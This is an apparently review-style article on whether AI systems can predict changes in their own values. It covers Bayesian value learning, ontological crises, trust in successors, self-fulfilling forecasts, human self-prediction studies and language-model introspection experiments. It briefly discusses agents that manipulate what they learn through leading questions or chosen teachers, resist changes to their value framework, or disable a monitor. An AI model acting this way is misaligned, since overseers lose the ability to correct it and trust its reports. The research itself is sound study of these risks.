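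| Panel's answer | Probability | Credence in "interests" afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 69% | 0.63 / 0.69 = 91.3% | up 21.3 points |
| Wishes | 31% | 0.07 / 0.31 = 22.6% | down 47.4 points |
| Average | | 70% | 0 |

The average comes back to exactly 70 percent, and this isn't a coincidence of the numbers. For any hypothesis h and any observation that will turn out to be o or not-o,

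P(h | o)P(o) + P(h | not-o)P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h).

Armstrong calls this result "conservation of expected evidence" and the corresponding requirement on values "conservation of expected ethics". He relates it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly holds that an agent that knows its future probabilities should have those probabilities now.

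The assistant can know in advance that its view will change, and even that a rise is more likely than a fall. But it can't coherently expect a change on average, because the less likely fall is larger and cancels the likely rise. This gives a listener a way to check a self-forecast. If an AI predicts that learning more about ethics will certainly leave it less attached to honesty, it should be less attached to honesty already. If it isn't, either its beliefs are incoherent or it expects something other than learning, such as retraining that it doesn't regard as evidence.

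But an agent can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Suppose the real panel endorses interests only 40 percent of the time. Over many consultations like this one, the average credence afterwards would be 0.4 × 91.3 + 0.6 × 22.6, or about 50 percent. The assistant's values would drift by 20 points on average, in a direction it had no reason to expect, even though it was honest and reasoned correctly. The theorem constrains the agent's expectations, which are only as accurate as its model of the people it will learn from.

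The simple theorem also applies only when values change by Bayesian updating. Gandhi's pill changes values without supplying any evidence about which values are right, and fine-tuning may do the same. Reflection is harder to place because an ideal Bayesian agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it learns nothing by thinking. A real agent may hold a belief without yet knowing what it implies, which *Embedded Agency* calls logical uncertainty. Adding each newly proved result to an ordinary probability distribution doesn't fix this, since the agent's beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates. One alternative, logical induction, requires only that the agent avoid sure losses on bets that involve quickly computable parts of logic. Herd's SuperClaude would be learning from its own reasoning as it worked out what "helpfulness" commits it to, so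 the theorem doesn't guarantee that its values won't change in a predictable direction.

### When the agent steers what it learns

So far the assistant has asked its question and waited for the answer. Armstrong mainly studies an agent that predicts the answer and acts on the prediction. Because this agent already has some values while it is learning others, it has reasons to influence what it learns.

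His "Cake or Death" example comes from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or that it should value deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 on the view that values it. It can ask which view is correct before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

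A careless design makes the agent judge its later conduct by its present mixture of values. If told that cake is right, it will bake one cake, which the mixture values at 0.5. If told that death is right, it will cause three deaths, which the mixture values at 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent avoids the question. Armstrong's formula corrects this mistake by valuing each world with the utility function that is correct there. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

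A subtler problem remains after this correction. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its programming changes its values only when it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If the choice had been between three cakes and one death, the agent would have given up some utility to get the answer. In both cases, the agent can predict how its values would change but hasn't updated them accordingly. Conservation of expected ethics rules this out by requiring that no action change the expected probability of any utility function being correct.

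Even that requirement leaves a gap. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three units of one thing or one of the other, but won't learn which is which until just before it acts. It values its prospects at 1.5, because it will make three of whichever is easy, with an even chance that this is the right thing. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the moral option is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear "the hard one". Cake and death remain equally likely to be correct, so the average hasn't changed, but the agent will avoid the source because listening would lead it to make only one unit of the right thing, worth 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it holds conditional on every fact. He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies it, or whether it is too strong to be useful.

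Asking such an agent about its future values is problematic because it can make its own forecast come true. Armstrong mentions that it could choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, use leading questions, or present hypothetical cases known to draw a particular reaction. An assistant could sincerely say that it will adopt whatever values people teach it, and then choose who teaches it. Observers could look for this by checking whether the questions it asks depend on the answers it expects.

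Armstrong also describes an agent with no motive to steer. When it receives a signal to switch from utility function u to utility function v, it adopts

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails).

Suppose the agent expects 10 units of u if the switch fails and 4 units of v if it succeeds. After the switch it pursues v − 4 + 10, which it expects to be worth 10, so it gains nothing by blocking or hurrying the change. It would therefore have no stake in what it forecasts about its later values. But Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may later value for a tiny gain now. The agent is indifferent only to the kinds of change its designers provided for. Making an agent uncertain about its values does not ensure indifference either, since Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that it would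 still resist changes to the framework it uses to handle the uncertainty, even if that framework were flawed.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The concepts of cake and death don't change in Armstrong's example. But after an ontological shift, when an agent adopts a new model of the world, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model at all, it has to decide what its goal refers to before it can plan.

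De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old utility function to the result. If U is the old utility function and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, the new utility function is U ∘ φ.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction. Translating a situation into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give roughly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and uses a computer to search for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

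He tests this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, on square 4. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map that the computer found, with rounded values. De Blanc considers only this goal; the last column applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand on old square 3.

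| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end of the corridor still wants to reach it, as one would hope. De Blanc admits it is just possible that the agent should instead stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected.

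The other agent's case is much less clear. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same square. In the new one, they describe squares 3 and 4 respectively. The map favors square 4, but if the designers had wanted the agent two steps from a door on the left, square 3 would be correct. The old utility function assigned a number to the square without recording why, so the answer depends on the method of translation. Even the method may not give a unique answer, since de Blanc's search started from random values and found several local optima, maps that no small adjustment would improve. He reports the best result from ten runs, and he calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

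Before the discovery, the second agent could have forecast that it would keep wanting the third square. But it couldn't have resolved this ambiguity by introspection unless it had some further reason for wanting that square. It also couldn't have done the translation early, because the translation requires the new model.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal by its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may manipulate them. A more promising answer, from *Embedded Agency*, is that everything people value seems to exist in high-level models of the world, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. If an AI's values are similar, a new theory of physics needn't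 make its forecasts of them wrong. But *Embedded Agency* leaves open what happens when high-level concepts, such as "what the user wants", change.

### Trusting a successor without predicting its moves

A forecast may also have to cover a later self that is much more intelligent. If an agent could work out everything its smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent can still reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincing characters much smarter than himself.

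Such reasoning is possible because outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would do so effectively.

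An observer who expects Deep Blue to win knows more than how likely each move is. Imagine a program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. She makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes her expect to beat it sooner.

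Agents rely on their own future thinking in a similar way. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city without planning each footstep, trusting that their future self will manage the details. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that a chess player that understood itself wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. It can judge this without knowing what those thoughts will be.

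An AI might therefore forecast "I will still be trying to cure this disease" with justified confidence while having little idea how. But overseers often need to know about the means, such as whether the AI will mislead a regulator or disable a monitor that slows the work down. The means become harder to predict as the AI becomes more intelligent, because a more capable planner considers options that its earlier self never thought of. An agent could make a firm prediction about such acts if avoiding them were part of its goal rather than a choice of method, but the prediction would depend on the goal surviving with its meaning intact.

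Deep Blue is also an easy case, because checkmate has an exact definition. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's ideas may make no sense to the helper, who could make it appear to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. A much smarter successor may see its earlier self this way, so even if it sincerely tried to serve the old goals, it might still have to decide what they were.

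The formal work is about how an agent can justify trusting a successor at all. Ordinary expected-utility theory is little help because it assumes an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and such an agent could compute its successor's actions in advance. Fallenstein and Soares therefore review models in which agents approve their successors by formal proof. They doubt that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but consider formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Embedded Agency* describes two opposing dangers that such an agent must avoid.

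The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent argues that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor, which reasons the same way, must therefore reason soundly too. By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so an agent that tries to justify trusting its successor this way ends up with an inconsistent theory.

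The procrastination paradox affects agents that trust their successors without adequate grounds. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. Each morning it concludes that it need not press the button today because tomorrow's version will. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows, in a model based on formal logic, that a naive approach can lead an agent into this error.

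The Löbian obstacle may not matter much for self-forecasts. People predict their own conduct every day without proving that their reasoning is consistent, and a useful forecast needs only a well-founded probability. However, Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the difficulties carry over to early systems that combine logic with probability. The lack of proof matters more over a long series of modifications. If each of 100 successive versions has an independent 99 percent chance of passing on the goal intact, the chance that all do is about 37 percent.

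### Forecasts that alter what they predict

The forecasts considered so far don't affect the agent's behavior, but an announced forecast can. An assistant that has said it will refuse a request may refuse because it said so, and a model that edits its own prompt could write the forecast into its future instructions. Training can also link forecasts to behavior. In one fine-tuning experiment, training a model's self-forecast also changed its behavior.

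Let f be the probability of refusing that the assistant announces, and g(f) the probability that it does refuse after announcing f. The forecast is self-consistent if

g(f) = f.

Suppose an assistant that announces a probability f of refusing will then refuse with probability g(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f. If it announces 20 percent, it will refuse 32 percent of the time, so announcing the forecast makes it false. Only a forecast of 50 percent is accurate. More generally, a self-consistent forecast always exists if g is continuous, meaning that small changes in the announcement never cause sudden jumps in behavior. The refusal rate can't be below the forecast at f = 0 or above it at f = 1, so the two must be equal at some f from 0 to 1.

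If an agent's behavior changes abruptly in response to its own forecast, there may be no accurate forecast for it to make. For example, an agent might always refuse if it has announced less than a 50 percent chance of refusing, and never refuse otherwise. Every forecast it could make is wrong. Knowing more about itself would not help, because announcing any forecast leads it to act in a way that makes the forecast wrong.

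An agent can't always solve this problem by simulating itself, either. If it predicts its action by running a complete copy of itself, and the copy does the same, the computation never ends. *Embedded Agency* describes a theoretical solution to such problems called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, and a reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it. It avoids paradox by randomizing its answer wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Similarly, if both players in rock-paper-scissors choose each move at random a third of the time, neither can gain by predicting the other. If the contrary agent tossed a fair coin whenever it announced exactly 50 percent, that announcement would be correct. Reflective oracles show that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but agents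 built on them need unlimited computing power, so a real system couldn't use this method.

There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose that announcing a forecast strengthens whatever tendency it expresses, so that g(f) = 3f² − 2f³. The assistant then refuses about 65 percent of the time after announcing 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the time after announcing 40 percent. The self-consistent forecasts are 0, 50 and 100 percent. If the assistant keeps revising its announcement to match its behavior, it moves toward certain refusal when it starts above 50 percent and toward certain compliance when it starts below. "I will certainly refuse" and "I will certainly comply" would each be honest and accurate once said. A researcher who hears either one and sees the assistant follow through still doesn't know what it would have done if nobody had asked.

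## How well people predict changes in their own values

People are the only reflective agents whose self-forecasts researchers have been able to check years later. The best-known result is that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will change little in the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named this pattern in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), after finding it in studies of more than 19,000 people, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show.

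### The end of history illusion

In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to rate them again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, rather than following the same people for ten years. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over the previous one.

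The forecasts showed less change than the memories, even among people over 50, though the gap narrowed with age. Measured as a standardized regression coefficient, the gap was 0.46 for values, 0.14 for personality and 0.19 for preferences such as favorite foods and hobbies. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years earlier.

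If people exaggerate how much they used to differ, the gap between remembered and predicted change could come from bad memory instead of bad forecasting. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the research for relying on such memories. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly check this for personality, because a separate survey had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They compared the samples using a correlation that equals 1 when nothing changes. It was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so people seemed to remember change accurately but predict too little of it. They had no such check for values.

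The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more damaging objection. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with a person who scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move 15 points in the next decade, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single forecast is halfway between 35 and 65, which is 50. She seems to predict no change when she in fact expects a change of 15 points. In general, if x is the present score and X the unknown future one,

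|E[X] − x| ≤ E|X − x|.

The forecasters reported something like their expected net change, while the people looking back reported how much they had changed in either direction. An ideal learner of the kind Armstrong describes, whose expected future credence equals its present one, would show the "illusion" of predicting less change than it later reports, without making any mistake.

The study of preferences has a similar flaw, as Berreby explains in an article on Ellenberg's argument. Suppose a woman thinks that each of five favorites has an independent 40 percent chance of changing. Each is more likely to stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though she should expect two on average and has a 92 percent chance of at least one. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, all five answers are honest. An AI that answered five questions about its values this way would give its listener a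 false picture. A researcher could avoid this by asking for probabilities.

Berreby says only one of the studies compares like with like. This is presumably the one that asked 1,163 people directly how much they had "changed as a person" and how much they would change. It found the gap too. But *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that the effect largely disappeared when readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the data sets that could be reanalyzed.

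### Following the same people

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, avoided relying on memory by surveying the same young adults again, 155 after a year and 203 after four months that included graduation from college. Participants predicted changes about 0.7 standard deviations smaller than those that occurred. Ellenberg's objection also applies to this figure, and random variation in how people answer questionnaires makes actual change look larger than it is.

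The errors in direction are harder to explain away. On a short personality measure in the one-year study, about half the participants declined by an average of 12.3 points after predicting a gain of 3.6. The other half improved by 13.1 points after predicting a gain of 7.7. On average, participants expected to gain almost six points and gained less than one. Uncertainty about direction can't produce that error, because well-calibrated forecasters should be right on average as a group. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since those who improved had predicted larger gains than those who declined. Values showed the same pattern, although "improvement" there meant only rating values as more important, which a separate group had generally judged desirable.

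Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, surveyed 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but few other studies have checked forecasts over such a long period. About 36 percent of participants expected too little change, 26 percent expected too much and 38 percent were accurate. Younger people overestimated their future satisfaction and older people underestimated it, while average satisfaction hardly changed.

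Harris and Busseri report a correlation of 0.36 between people's forecasts of their future satisfaction and their actual satisfaction nine years later. People's satisfaction at the time of the forecast was a better predictor (0.52), and so was their satisfaction nine years before the forecast (0.45). An observer would have done better by assuming that people's relative satisfaction would stay much the same than by relying on their forecasts.

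The psychologist Nicholas Epley told WFSU (2013) that people who want to know what their next ten years will be like should probably look at their last ten. Using past change to estimate the amount of future change would correct forecasts of too little change, but it can fail where the pace of change depends on age. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience and expected no further increase, which matches how openness usually develops.

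General beliefs about people can also be wrong. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated the main personality traits as changing less than almost anything else. In data from 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Anyone who used popular opinion to correct a forecast of their own personality would have kept much of the error.

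The illusion may not be a general feature of minds that think about themselves, either. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The British participants also felt more distant from their past selves, and seem to have used that feeling to judge how much they had changed. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura also found cultural differences among about 5,000 Japanese and American adults.

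### Predicting one's own generosity

People also misjudge what they will do within weeks, when their values have had little time to change. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who think they are kinder than others are wrong about themselves or about the others. In one of their studies, 83 percent of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, but only 43 percent did. The students had expected 56 percent of their peers to buy one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reviews this and later experiments.

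| Situation | Prediction for self | Prediction for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game that tempts each player to betray the other | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up the pieces when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick up the pieces in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

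People predicted others' behavior too generously in every row, but much less so than their own. The last two rows suggest why. People knew that bystanders make others less likely to help, and estimated the size of the effect fairly well, but thought bystanders wouldn't change their own behavior. Dunning argues that people predict their own behavior from their intentions and character, and other people's behavior from the pressures on them.

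Another experiment by Epley and Dunning had students divide a hard task and an easy one between themselves and someone else. According to ScienceBlog (2001), many predicted that they would take the hard task, particularly if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easy one, and it made no difference whether the other person was a child.

Dunning reports little sign that someone who overestimates her generosity still knows better than an outsider whether she is more generous than her neighbor. In one study, people's predictions of whether they would vote correlated 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who knew five facts about each person's view of the election. Roommates and parents predicted how long students' romances would last better than the students did. People do know more than outsiders about the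 feelings they hide, such as doubt and anxiety, but that is knowledge of their present state.

The bias toward flattering predictions isn't universal. Dunning describes a summer school on Mallorca where children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away far fewer candies than they had predicted, while children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave away about as many as they had predicted. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, describes Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad's attempt to replicate a study in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted.

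### Explaining one's own choices

People may make such errors partly because they don't observe what drives their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked why they did something, they judge which causes would plausibly produce such behavior, much as an observer would. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

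If this is right, a person who predicts her own behavior may be using the same kind of theory. Even if she is sincere, she will predict well where the theory is good and badly where her behavior depends on an influence that seems implausible.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) replied that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experiments seemed to demand of them. It also objected to their inference that people lack inside access because their explanations resemble observers' guesses. A person who really knows why she left a party early may give the same reason that an observer would guess.

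Other critics argued that the theory never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of a related experiment showed people had some access to them. They thought it more useful to ask when people have access than whether they do. For example, someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can report the steps passing through her attention without knowing why they occurred to her. The stockings experiment is good evidence that people can be unaware of a particular influence, but it doesn't show that they are unaware of every influence.

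### Experiences that change the person who judges them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, such as what it is like to see color for the first time. Some also change what she cares about most. Paul argues that having a child can do both, and she uses the imagined choice to become a vampire as a purer example. Better introspection would not solve the problem of predicting such changes, because the person lacks knowledge that only the experience can give her.

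The ordinary way to make a decision is to ask how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that a person deciding whether to become a parent can't do this if the value of becoming one depends on what it would be like for her, because she can't know that beforehand. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to judge it by the values she has now or by those she would acquire. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

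This is a stronger argument against evaluating a new life beforehand than against predicting it. A woman may be unable to imagine loving her child and still predict that she will, because most parents say they love theirs. Their testimony helps, but she may differ from them, and their approval of parenthood comes from values that parenthood gave them. Similarly, if every vampire recommends becoming one, that is good evidence that she would be glad to have become a vampire, but much weaker evidence that she has reason to become one now.

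Richard Pettigrew defends a version of ordinary decision theory in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that a person who doesn't know how much she would value an outcome can treat this like any other uncertainty and assign probabilities using testimony and statistics. To account for changes in her values, she combines the utilities of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight.

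Suppose, leaving out past selves, that a woman now values becoming a parent at −2. Parents' testimony gives her an 80 percent chance of valuing it at 10 afterwards and a 20 percent chance of valuing it at −5, for an average of 7. She would value remaining childless at 3 both now and later. If her present self has weight w, she should become a parent when

−2w + 7(1 − w) > 3,

which means when w is below about 44 percent. The calculation assumes that her present and future selves measure value on a common scale, which is hard to justify. Paul can also object that a decision based on statistics about others leaves out the woman's own perspective. For self-forecasts, the useful part is the 80 percent, which comes from people who have already changed. The weights only determine what she should do about it.

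### What carries over to AI systems

Developers can get better evidence than parents' testimony. They can copy an assistant, give the copy the planned training and compare its behavior with the original's. The copy starts with exactly the same dispositions, so there is much less doubt that its experience is relevant. The objection about vampires still applies to the copy's opinion of its new values, so developers would need to test its behavior as well as ask whether it approves. They can only do this for changes they already know how to make.

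Epley's advice to look back is harder for an AI to follow. An assistant may not remember earlier conversations, and it may know nothing about how earlier versions behaved unless its developers supply the records. Even then, past change may be a poor guide. The people in these studies changed over years or decades of ordinary life, while a developer can alter a model's values directly in one round of training, using data unlike anything in the model's history.

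AI systems also may not share the causes of human error. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of themselves, and that they mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for evidence that it is unlikely. A language model may have neither tendency, although experimenters have found a self-flattering bias in some models' predictions of their own behavior. The human studies therefore can't establish the size or direction of an AI's errors. But people's forecasts were sometimes less accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming no change, which is a reason to compare an AI's forecasts with the same alternatives.

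## Experiments on whether language models have inside knowledge of their own dispositions

In one study that Dunning reviewed, strangers were almost as accurate as people themselves at predicting whether those people would vote. A model's self-forecast could be similarly redundant. It is more useful than an outsider's prediction only if the model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral data lacks. If the model has no such access, developers could train another model on a record of the first model's behavior and use the second model's predictions instead.

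### Training two models to predict one of them

The standard test for privileged access compares how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. Researchers record model A's responses to many prompts and train both A and a second model, B, to answer the same questions about those responses. Then they ask both models how A would respond to prompts that neither has seen. Both models learned from the same data, so if A predicts itself better, the difference probably comes from something inside A.

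Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a similar comparison to test whether models know which questions they can answer, with mixed but mostly positive results. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, extended it to other behavior and found a clear advantage for self-prediction. They asked models to predict small properties of a response, such as its second character, whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about properties because a model could otherwise pass by just answering the prompt, and they didn't let the models reason in writing first. They trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on other sets of tasks. Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

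| Model to predict | What the predictors had to say about it | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of its short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | Properties of its short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whether it will change its answer when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being the better predictor in general. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The self-trained models also gave more accurate probabilities, even though the training data contained only each model's most likely answer. On one task, self-training cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from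 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues then changed a model that had already learned to predict its own behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also altered its responses to other prompts, and gave it no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. So the model was not relying only on memorized facts about its earlier behavior. But it made these predictions after the change, and a developer who wants to know what an assistant will value after next month's training needs the prediction before that training, when the assistant can draw only on its current dispositions.

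When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may abandon a correct answer to please them. Of the behaviors in the table, this one, in the last row, is the closest to a disposition that would worry safety researchers. Llama learned to predict when it would do this, but GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behavior slightly better. Models trained to predict themselves did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

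Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation: in a single pass through its network, the model works out what it would say and then reports the requested property of that answer. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and report "u". A movie review is too long to produce in a single pass. If this explanation is right, self-prediction works best for short answers, where developers need it least because they can run the model on a short prompt and look at the answer. It also works only if a description of a situation produces the same response as the situation itself.

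### What later work made of the self-prediction advantage

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that one model might predict its own behavior better than another model does without introspecting, because the two had different training data or built-in tendencies. Testing whether each model predicts itself better than the other does doesn't fully answer this, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles another. If each model's guesses lean toward what it would say itself, each will have an advantage on its own behavior. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that simulating one's own processing counts as privileged access, but deny that it shows introspection in the stronger sense of forming representations about one's own internal states. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants forecasts,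 because a simulation that gives the right answer is useful either way.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, later got a positive result without fine-tuning. They gave current models several tasks, such as predicting a given word of their own response, and found that models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not been trained on the behavior they had to predict. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which models give very different answers, so a model that assumed the others would answer as it does was bound to do badly.

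One of their tasks is closer to forecasting the result of reflection. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and recorded what it chose after reasoning in writing. They also asked it, without written reasoning, either to choose immediately or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. This suggests that the model can anticipate some effects of its own reasoning within a single response, but a well-trained outsider might have predicted the choices just as accurately.

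### Describing a newly learned habit

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models to have a particular habit and then asked them about it. The training examples displayed the habit but never described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the three main settings with other models:

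- A model that had learned to choose risky gambles over safe ones had to say, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety. All of its answers fitted its habit.
- A model that had learned to write insecure code had to say whether its code was secure. About 85 percent of its answers fitted.
- A model that had learned to steer a conversation so that the other person said a secret word had to identify or hint at the word. Between 56 and 72 percent of its answers fitted, depending on the word and the method of fine-tuning.

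These models were reporting a recently acquired disposition, which is what a developer would want to know about after training. The reports can also follow later changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly harmful described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back when further training corrected the behavior. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' ability to describe learned behavior without being trained to do so unreliable.

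When a model fine-tuned to take risks reports that tendency, it may not be using privileged access. Anyone who read the fine-tuning data could see that the model was learning to take risks, and Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that follow from the training data. Singh and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The models could then report those weights accurately. An outsider couldn't have guessed the weights from the question, but the models may have stored them during training rather than observed themselves applying them.

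Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They could produce nearly all the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity and changing nothing else. The pattern for gambling had almost nothing in common with the pattern for insecure code. A simple explanation is that a pattern meaning something like "risk" makes the model both favor risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would then be true because it has the same cause as the behavior, but the model needn't have examined its behavior to give it.

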